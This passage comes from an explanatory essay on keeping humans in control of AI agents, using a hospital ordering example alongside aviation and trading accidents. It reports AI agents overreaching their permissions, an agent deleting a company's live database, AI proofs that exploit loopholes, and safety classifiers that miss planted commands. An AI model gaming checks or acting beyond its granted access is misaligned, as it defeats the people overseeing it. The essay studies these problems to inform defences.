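| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People who accepted a wrong answer with the ordinary trace had doubts, which might have led them to check again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, they were as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. This result comes from only 12 people, and the confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero. Clearer displays don't always have this effect. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the organised display than with the log. Still, a designer who asks users whether they feel well informed could easily choose the interface that misleads them.

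Approvals can also shape how a model behaves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The model would then become better at getting approval from tired people, without anyone intending it.

### Losing the skill to check

The problem is older than generative AI. One of Bainbridge's ironies of automation is that the operator has to take over without recent practice, and several others apply directly to approval. She noted that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source of information on which very little happens. And if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that the decision is correct and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

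Bainbridge observed that the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, so the plant depends on skills that later operators will never acquire. This is easy to overlook while a new system is working well. The hospital's manager can spot an implausible forecast because she made forecasts for years, but her successor may start with the model's forecasts. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

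Evidence from medicine suggests that even experienced people can lose skill quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

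A fall of 6 percentage points is large for something that patients' lives may depend on. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors find adenomas without AI, which is a slightly different skill from noticing one that the AI has missed. The second skill probably depends on the first, but they may not decline at the same rate.

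### Planted errors, rotation and unaided practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists many possible remedies without testing them. Three aim directly at inattention and loss of skill, and older research on screening and aviation gives some idea of how well they might work.

An organisation can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. This measures reviewers' attention and may also improve it. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reported that several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets had failed, but that short bursts of practice worked when targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects, so it also leads to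 some extra false alarms.

For the hospital, this would mean giving the manager a short set of orders with many planted errors, showing her which ones were wrong, and then returning her to real orders. Scattering a few errors through the year would give only a rough estimate of the share she catches. If she caught 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The ordering system would also have to block any planted order that she approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cautions that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may start using the scores to judge performance.

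Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a brief version in a flight simulation. Participants had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed, and at first they missed many failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected more failures than participants who had never taken over. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it is better evidence that rotation restores attention during a shift than that it preserves skill over years.

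The doctors in the colonoscopy study kept doing some examinations without AI throughout, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell. Occasional unaided practice may not be enough to preserve skill, or it may matter what people practise. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even those who rarely did so. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

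The hospital's manager would do better to work out some of the orders from scratch, before she sees the model's figure, because just typing in a few by hand would achieve little. This would take up time the model was supposed to save, but she would also start phoning the wards again.

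## What fixed rules and automated checks can decide

Software can settle a request without anyone's attention, and it checks the fiftieth request as thoroughly as the first. Vendors often call such software a "guardrail", but the word covers at least three mechanisms, and authority lies in a different place in each.

A *fixed rule* compares an action with written conditions, such as the finance department's limit of $25,000 per order. Whoever writes the rule decides every future case it covers without seeing any of them.

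A *learned classifier* is a model that uses patterns in its training examples to estimate whether an action is acceptable. Nobody writes down the conditions, so it is harder to say who decided a given case. The developers chose the examples and how cautious to make the classifier, and the hospital chose to rely on it, but neither decided what should happen to an order for gloves.

A *formal checker* tests whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. It can confirm that the proof establishes a particular statement, so whoever writes the statement makes the important choices.

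### A harmless order stopped and a harmful one placed

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common form of execution gate. It applies "deny" rules first and "allow" rules next, and sends whatever is left to a person. The hospital could set one up like this:

1. Deny any order that comes from an unapproved supplier, costs more than $25,000 or exceeds the remaining budget.
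2. Allow any other order of up to $10,000.
3. Ask the manager about the rest.

The sequence of the rules matters because an order can match two of them. A $500 order from an unapproved supplier matches both the first rule and the second, so a gate that applied the "allow" rule first would place the order.

| Order | Cost | What the gate does | What the hospital would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 boxes of the usual gloves | $12,800 | Asks the manager | The same |
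| 3,200 boxes after an outbreak has emptied the storeroom | $25,600 | Denies it | To place it |
| 400 boxes of latex gloves for a ward with patients allergic to latex | $2,400 | Allows it | To stop it |

The outbreak order is just eight weeks' normal supply, but it is $600 over the limit, so the gate denies it before the manager can approve it. To get the wards their gloves, she would have to split the order into two of $12,800 and approve both.

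The latex order meets every condition because the supplier is on the list, the price is low and no rule covers allergies. The gate therefore places the order without anyone seeing it.

Finance could fix both cases by requiring the manager's approval for large orders and for anything containing latex. Each fix takes more of the manager's time, and neither will catch the next unexpected problem. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. They recommend sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The hospital's gate sorts them by price, which is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether an item such as a box of gloves could harm a patient.

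### Rules that depend on a classifier

A classifier can respond to risks that nobody listed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an early version of the classifier that missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's test. If the classifier blocks an action, the coding agent has to try another approach, and repeated blocks eventually trigger a request to the user. Anthropic warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or the agent has too little information about its environment. A classifier at the hospital would have the same problem with the latex gloves unless it had access to the patients' allergy information.

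Many rules that look fixed also need a classifier before they can work. To enforce "Never delete anything", for example, software has to determine which actions delete something. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a classifier, which reads the name, description and input format of each tool available to an AI agent and labels what the tool can do.

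Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, using labels from human annotators as the standard. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and stopped 4% of those that a rule should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses only to 11%, because the classifier was often confident when wrong, and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan also had the classifier label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs.

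The error rates might be lower in ordinary use because the test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, or higher because Yan didn't test tools whose descriptions were written to deceive. Either way, choosing "never" may block most but not all of the actions a user wants to rule out.

### What no guard can get right every time

Better engineering can reduce such errors, but for some policies it can't remove them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this for an idealised language model that can produce any finite text. The paper treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes all others.

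Their main theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and an exact guard can serve as the algorithm, because anyone could give it a text and read the verdict.

Some policies have no such algorithm. Suppose the hospital forbids any program that would delete its stock records. The model then writes a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the records if the calculation ever ends. To judge the program, the guard has to work out whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

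The guard must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a list of exceptions could correct them all and produce an exact guard, which is impossible. So a guard that never passes a forbidden program must block infinitely many harmless ones. Amer and colleagues show that the same is true when the policy forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic.

This leaves a good deal possible:

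- Software can enforce a ban on particular phrases exactly.
- If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle. But for the policies above, no general method can build one from the length limit.
- If every program must finish within a known number of steps, running it in isolation for that long settles what it does.
- A monitor can watch a program as it runs and stop it just before any action on a list. This is exact as long as the monitor sees every action and can stop each one.
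- A guard can be wrong very rarely in ordinary use, because the theorem counts possible texts and not how often they come up.

The monitor is the most useful of these for the hospital. The hospital's ordering system can refuse a payment to an unlisted account when the model's code attempts one, without having to predict what the code will do. This approach doesn't work if the text itself is harmful. To stop the model from sending the finance director a misleading report, a monitor would have to judge the report before delivery, which is the original problem.

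A guard with a low average error can also allow large losses if someone is looking for its errors. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the guard half the time, and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then at least $50 per request, even if the guard handles every other request correctly.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust a general promise that a system will never produce anything harmful. It is less relevant to any particular product, since real systems limit the length of their outputs. It also doesn't explain the latex gloves, because a computer can decide every condition in the hospital's gate instantly, and the gate perfectly enforced a policy that was wrong. Amer and colleagues stress this difference between enforcing a policy correctly and having the right policy. They add that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because a guard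 may withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They want each policy to state which errors are tolerable, in what use and against what kind of attacker, and to name people with the information, time and authority to revise or suspend the policy.

### When users write the rules themselves

If a policy can be wrong because its author didn't know the case, it might help to have the people affected write it. Yan tested this in a preregistered experiment in August 2026. The analysis covered 113 people from outside the software industry, each of whom supervised a simulated AI assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

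One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had already screened the actions. It let eight through and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Members of the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

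| | Approves every action | AI model screens first | Writes own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with AI screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time, and they didn't bring the assistant's actions closer to the preferences people had stated beforehand, although Yan had predicted they would. All three groups reported feeling in control.

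The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later in the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was understandable for spending, where "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass. It was a worse choice for private information, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked no legitimate action. Participants didn't know what the assistant would try, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for this category, while only 10 chose "never".

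The reason the rule-writers approved so many requests is less clear. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not been asked about it, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't fully explain the result, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group even with automatic blocks counted as refusals, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the dangerous cases were already covered. We can't tell from this experiment, because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

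Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. The original sample showed a similar gap of 25 points, but it had only 16 rule-writers. The study involved no real money or messages. Some of the "overreach" may have been welcome, since everyone in the rule-writing group who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it.

This result suggests that the third line of the hospital's gate may be a weak point, because each order that falls under "ask" still depends on the same tired manager. Yan suggests having the software look for patterns in a user's approvals and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm. If the manager has approved the same gloves from the same supplier 20 times, she could allow that order up to a set quantity and keep "ask" for anything new.

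### What a proof checker leaves to people

Automated checking works best in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from accepted axioms and earlier results. A language model can therefore be useful for proposing proofs even if it often makes mistakes, because the kernel rejects the proofs that fail. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines of verified Lean code. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 16 months to read it all.

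Review without a formal checker gives much less assurance, even if several AI systems do it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, that GPT-6 Pro had repaired after an earlier error. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but a different AI-based tool, OSVerify, then found another error that broke the proof.

A Lean file can still prove less than it seems to. Its writer can put "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so somebody has to check that no gaps remain. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends extra tests for code written by AI, because the AI may exploit a loophole instead of proving the theorem.

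Software can also do much of this testing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which concerns a result in quantum computing, lists 228 automated checks for unproved steps and 68 for unexpected axioms. But the kernel couldn't determine whether the formal theorem meant the same as the one in the original paper. The team and one of the original paper's authors checked this by reading the theorem and every definition it depends on, looking for weakened conclusions and hidden assumptions.

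In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. It is one of the most prominent AI proofs so far, and a committee of five outside experts examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced, not whether it was valid, "which a computer settles".

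In early November, Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work it built on, which a proof checker doesn't examine.

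A theorem that is too weak is easy to miss because its proof contains no errors. Suppose the hospital wants proof that its ordering system can never overspend. A programmer writes the formal statement "the system never places an order that costs more than the recorded balance", and a checker confirms it. But if two orders arrive at the same moment, the system may compare each with the full balance before subtracting either, and their total can exceed the balance. The finance director would have to notice that the statement covers only one order at a time.

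The checker still helps greatly, because people can review the statement and its definitions instead of millions of lines of proof. But they have to know the subject well enough to recognise an inadequate statement. Also, few of the hospital's decisions can be expressed as a statement to prove.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A mathematician can wait for the checker to finish before relying on a proof, but trading software acts as it runs, so an error in its rules can do a lot of damage before anyone understands it. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years.

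Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the software's functions but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so on the eighth server, customers' orders started the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

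Knight Capital's software made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

People had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders or shown on the monitoring screen. Staff looked for the cause while trading continued, then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too.

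By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. No person could have reacted in that time, but an automated rule could have halted trading at that limit. The SEC faulted Knight for having no such automatic stop and for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

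The hospital could give its ordering system a similar stop, which would halt all purchases if an hour's orders exceeded, say, $50,000. Unlike the limits on single orders, the stop would work even if the error were in the ordering system's own rules, as long as it ran on separate software. It would also delay an urgent order for a scarce drug, so the hospital would need someone on call with the authority to release that order before anyone had found the fault.

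## Gaps, overlaps and conflicting commands between controllers

An automatic stop would be a fifth controller that can act on the hospital's orders, alongside the manager, the model, the finance department and the ordering system. The wards could still run out of gloves even if all five worked as intended.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around the possibility that a system can fail even when all its parts work. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices therefore disabled the cars when the ferries sailed, and although nothing had broken, the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

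In this theory, a *controller* is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that acts on a process to keep it within limits. The controller relies on a *process model*, its picture of the current state of the process, which *feedback* keeps up to date. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the process within its limits. A broken component can cause this, but an outdated process model can do just as much harm. Suppose a nurse moves 600 boxes of gloves to another building and doesn't record it. The stock record still shows 1,500 boxes, which is above the reorder level of 1,200, so the stock rule works as designed and places no order, although only 900 boxes remain.

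Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| A controller doesn't take an action that the situation requires | The manager leaves a glove order unapproved while stock runs down |
| A controller takes an action that causes harm | The ordering system buys latex gloves for a ward with allergic patients |
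| A controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager cancels an order after the supplier has dispatched it |
| A controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The emergency stop on purchases stays on for days after technicians have fixed the fault |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that no action is unsafe in itself. For example, stopping all purchases is the right response if purchasing software is out of control, but not if the week is simply busy. Each entry in a table of unsafe actions must therefore state the circumstances that make the action unsafe.

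The table is one step in Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of the controllers and the feedback between them, look for unsafe control actions of each kind, and work out what could cause them. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost, but they developed the method and so are not neutral judges. STPA considers worst cases and doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so it can show the hospital what might go wrong but not which problems are worth paying to prevent.

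### When two controllers share one process

Suppose the hospital lets both the manager and the model order gloves. Stock falls to 900 boxes, and each of them can order 2,400 more or do nothing.

| | Model orders | Model does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager orders** | 4,800 boxes arrive, and the storeroom overflows | The wards have enough |
| **Manager does nothing** | The wards have enough | The wards run out |

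Whether the manager should order depends entirely on what the model does, so examining only her actions or only the model's would not show which actions were unsafe.

The bottom right of the table is a *gap*, in which nobody acts because each controller relies on another to act. A gap can make two controllers worse than one. Suppose a manager working alone overlooks 10% of shortages, and a second person is added whose oversights are unrelated to the manager's. If both check as carefully as the manager did alone, only 1% of shortages go unnoticed. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, then 16% go unnoticed. Adding the second person makes things worse once each of them misses more than about 32%.

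The top left is an *overlap*, in which both controllers do the same job. Overlaps are wasteful but often harmless. A *conflict*, in which two controllers issue incompatible commands, is more dangerous. Suppose the manager cancels an order for gloves because a ward is closing. That night the model detects that stock is below target and reorders them. If she cancels and the model reorders again, the result depends on which of them acts last before the supplier's deadline.

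A controller can also be wrong about who is in charge. Suppose the purchasing software has a "draft" mode, in which orders wait for the manager, and an "automatic" mode, in which they go out overnight. While the manager is on holiday, a colleague switches it to automatic. When she returns, she leaves a doubtful order untouched, thinking it will wait, and the software sends it. This is *mode confusion*, in which a person expects the automation to behave as it does in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, found that pilots could lose track of the automation's mode, partly because it sometimes changed without a command from them.

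STPA can account for these problems. Thomas's teaching slides, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025), list conflicting control actions and missing or wrong communication with another controller among the possible causes of an accident. Analysts have also begun to apply the method to people working with newer kinds of machine. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) treats both human operators and technical components as parts of the system and looks for harmful actions and omissions by any of them.

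The four kinds of unsafe action describe one controller at a time, and the number of combinations grows quickly as controllers are added. If five controllers can each act or not act on a purchase, there are 32 combinations to consider, even ignoring timing.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Lake Constance, in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a warning system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

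BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller orders a descent | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
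| 21:35:03 | The air traffic controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | – | The crew reports the descent by radio, but the air traffic controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | – |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

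All 71 people died. BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the air traffic controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed the same one, the aircraft would probably have stayed apart. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original height when they collided, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS ordered, it would have passed above the descending Boeing.

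The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the captain replied that the air traffic controller was "guiding us down". Nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS took priority. The crew was wrong about which had priority, and so was its operations manual, which described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The designers of TCAS had intended pilots to follow it without exception. BFU described the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory.

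The air traffic controller's process model was also out of date. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he turned back to a delayed Airbus approaching another airport. He didn't know the Boeing was descending as well, because TCAS had no automatic link to the ground. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its descent, partly because the radio frequency was busy. Another transmission then drowned out part of the report.

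There were gaps on the ground too. Two air traffic controllers were on duty according to the rota, but one had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The remaining controller didn't know the tasks of three colleagues who were in the control room during maintenance work, including a manager who was there to support him. In a simple case of mode confusion, he also didn't know that the maintenance had put the radar system into a fallback mode that disabled the visual collision warning, and the system didn't indicate it.

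A radar controller in Karlsruhe spotted the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the main lines were off and the backup system had a fault. The Überlingen accident therefore involved broken components, but the two orders would have conflicted even if every telephone had worked.

Albright's *Case Study: DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes an earlier near-collision, over Japan in January 2001, in which a trainee air traffic controller contradicted a correct TCAS order to one of two airliners. The 677 people on board survived because the pilots saw each other in time. At Überlingen, darkness and the speed of approach made that impossible. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, according to Albright, but the international rules did not address it.

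### What the priority rule settles

Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS order to climb or descend, even if air traffic control says the opposite, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has since adopted this priority.

The rule settles which order a crew obeys and, just as importantly, lets each crew predict what the other will do. The TCAS order to climb was safe for the Tupolev only if the Boeing descended, so much of the danger would remain if some pilots followed the rule and others treated it as advice.

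TCAS is the better choice for top priority because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and needs no ground equipment. But it deals only with the immediate threat. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, quotes BFU's warning that a crew following TCAS may have to depart from air traffic control's instructions on vertical separation and from general right-of-way rules. A pilot who climbs to avoid one aircraft may leave the altitude that an air traffic controller had kept clear of others.

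Even with the rule, the air traffic controller may not know that TCAS has taken over. Until he finds out, he may keep giving orders that the crew must ignore and that take up radio time. The BFU therefore also recommended developing an automatic link to send TCAS orders to the ground.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software called MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling when pilots fly manually at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS lowers the nose by changing the *trim*, the setting of the horizontal tail. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

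KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces how this led to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people aboard. Engineers had just replaced the left sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading indicated that the nose was much too high, so MCAS kept pushing it down, as its designers had specified for such a reading.

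The captain could stop MCAS by trimming the nose up with a switch. But each time he released the switch, MCAS reset and usually started again within seconds. KNKT's timeline shows 21 activations in a little over five minutes, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. Neither the crew nor MCAS could override the other for long, as with the manager who keeps cancelling an order that the model keeps placing.

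The pilots had little chance of identifying the problem, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but a development error meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. This goes further than ordinary mode confusion, in which pilots misjudge which mode is active, because these pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

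Boeing had reasoned that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because an unwanted activation would look like a *runaway stabiliser*, a trim movement that the pilots haven't commanded, and they already had a procedure for that. The procedure could work. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same bad sensor, another crew used it, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But the crew of flight 610 also had a continuous stall warning, contradictory speed and altitude readings, and eight changes of heading from air traffic control, and they never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

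They might have done so if they had known about the previous flight. Its crew reported some of the faults in the aircraft's log, but did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the trim.

Another handover failed in flight when the captain asked the first officer to take control without telling him that he needed to keep trimming the nose up. The first officer replied "I have control", and six seconds later MCAS activated for eight seconds, moving the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The first officer trimmed up for only one second. Three activations later, the trim was at 0.3 units. Less than a minute after he took over, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

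KNKT also found weaknesses in the crew's performance. The first officer struggled to find the right checklist, and his training records showed earlier difficulty in handling aircraft. But Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly and in time, and only that assumption allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS (Werfelman, 2023, *Uncommanded Inputs*). The NTSB, the US accident investigator, agreed that erroneous sensor values had triggered MCAS, but considered it misleading to stress the lack of documentation, because Boeing had told all 737 MAX operators about MCAS four months before the crash. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB also argued that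 the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

Nobody had told the pilots in the first accident about the system, but the second crew's airline had been sent information about it. If the NTSB is right that the second crew could have recovered, sending that information to the airline wasn't enough to ensure that they did.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It now acts only once for each high reading, and can never move the trim further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so a single bad sensor now disables MCAS.

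### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the overlap, for example by letting only the model order gloves. This would prevent conflicts over gloves but leave the hospital with no backup. Leveson and Thomas note that it can be useful to let several operators each abort an operation without asking anyone. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it can be slow, and the person at the top depends on whoever is below.

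If both controllers stay, a priority rule can settle their conflicts in advance. It makes more sense to rank controllers by the quality of their information about a particular danger than to rank all people above all software, or the reverse. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew needed to follow TCAS over the air traffic controller, because TCAS was tracking the other aircraft and coordinating with it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS was acting on one bad sensor, and Boeing's redesign ensures that pilots can overpower it.

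Even a well-chosen ranking will sometimes be wrong. The hospital could rule that when the manager cancels an order, the model may not order the same item again for a week. This would end the nightly conflict over gloves. But if an outbreak began on the second day, the model could not order more gloves that week unless she lifted the block, and she might be away.

An explicit handover deals with doubt about who is in charge. The person leaving describes the situation and what they have been doing about it, and stays in charge until the other accepts. On flight 610, "I have control" settled who was flying but gave no information about how to fly the plane. Lion Air's procedures didn't require the captain to describe the handling problem. Six seconds was too short for a long briefing, but saying "keep trimming up" would have taken about one second. At the hospital, the manager could brief her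 deputy before every holiday and write down any order she has been cancelling. This takes perhaps 15 minutes each time, and people skip it because most of that time turns out to have been unnecessary.

Handovers work only if every controller also gets feedback about what the others are doing. If the model has no record that the manager cancelled an order and why, it will treat the missing gloves as an ordinary shortage. The manager needs to know when someone changes the software's mode.

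Feedback takes up attention, however. In Zurich, an audible collision alarm sounded 32 seconds before the aircraft collided, and nobody in the control room noticed it. On flight 610, the stall warning may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning, which could have alerted the pilots to MCAS. If the hospital sent the manager a message about everything the model did, she could easily miss the one telling her that orders now go out automatically. The hospital would do better to show the current mode permanently beside each order, and send messages only when the mode changes or when the model is about to reverse something she has done.

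## Failures when AI agents hold permissions to act

The manager can see from a label showing the current mode whether the model may place orders, but not what else it could do, which depends on the requests other software will accept from it. A service such as the hospital's ordering system usually recognises its users by a *credential*, such as a password or a *token*, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action, but it usually can't check why someone created the token or whether they meant the program sending it to use it.

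An agent can also act without a credential of its own. Coding agents run on the user's computer with the user's privileges (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*), so they may be able to change files unrelated to the task. The *harness*, the program that carries out a model's requests, may stop an agent from deleting files with its built-in file tool but also offer a tool that runs any typed command, including commands that delete files.

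These sources of authority combine. Suppose the hospital lets the model read a shared folder and place orders of up to $10,000. If the manager saved her password in that folder, the model can do everything she can. Nobody meant to allow this, and a list of the model's official permissions wouldn't show it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

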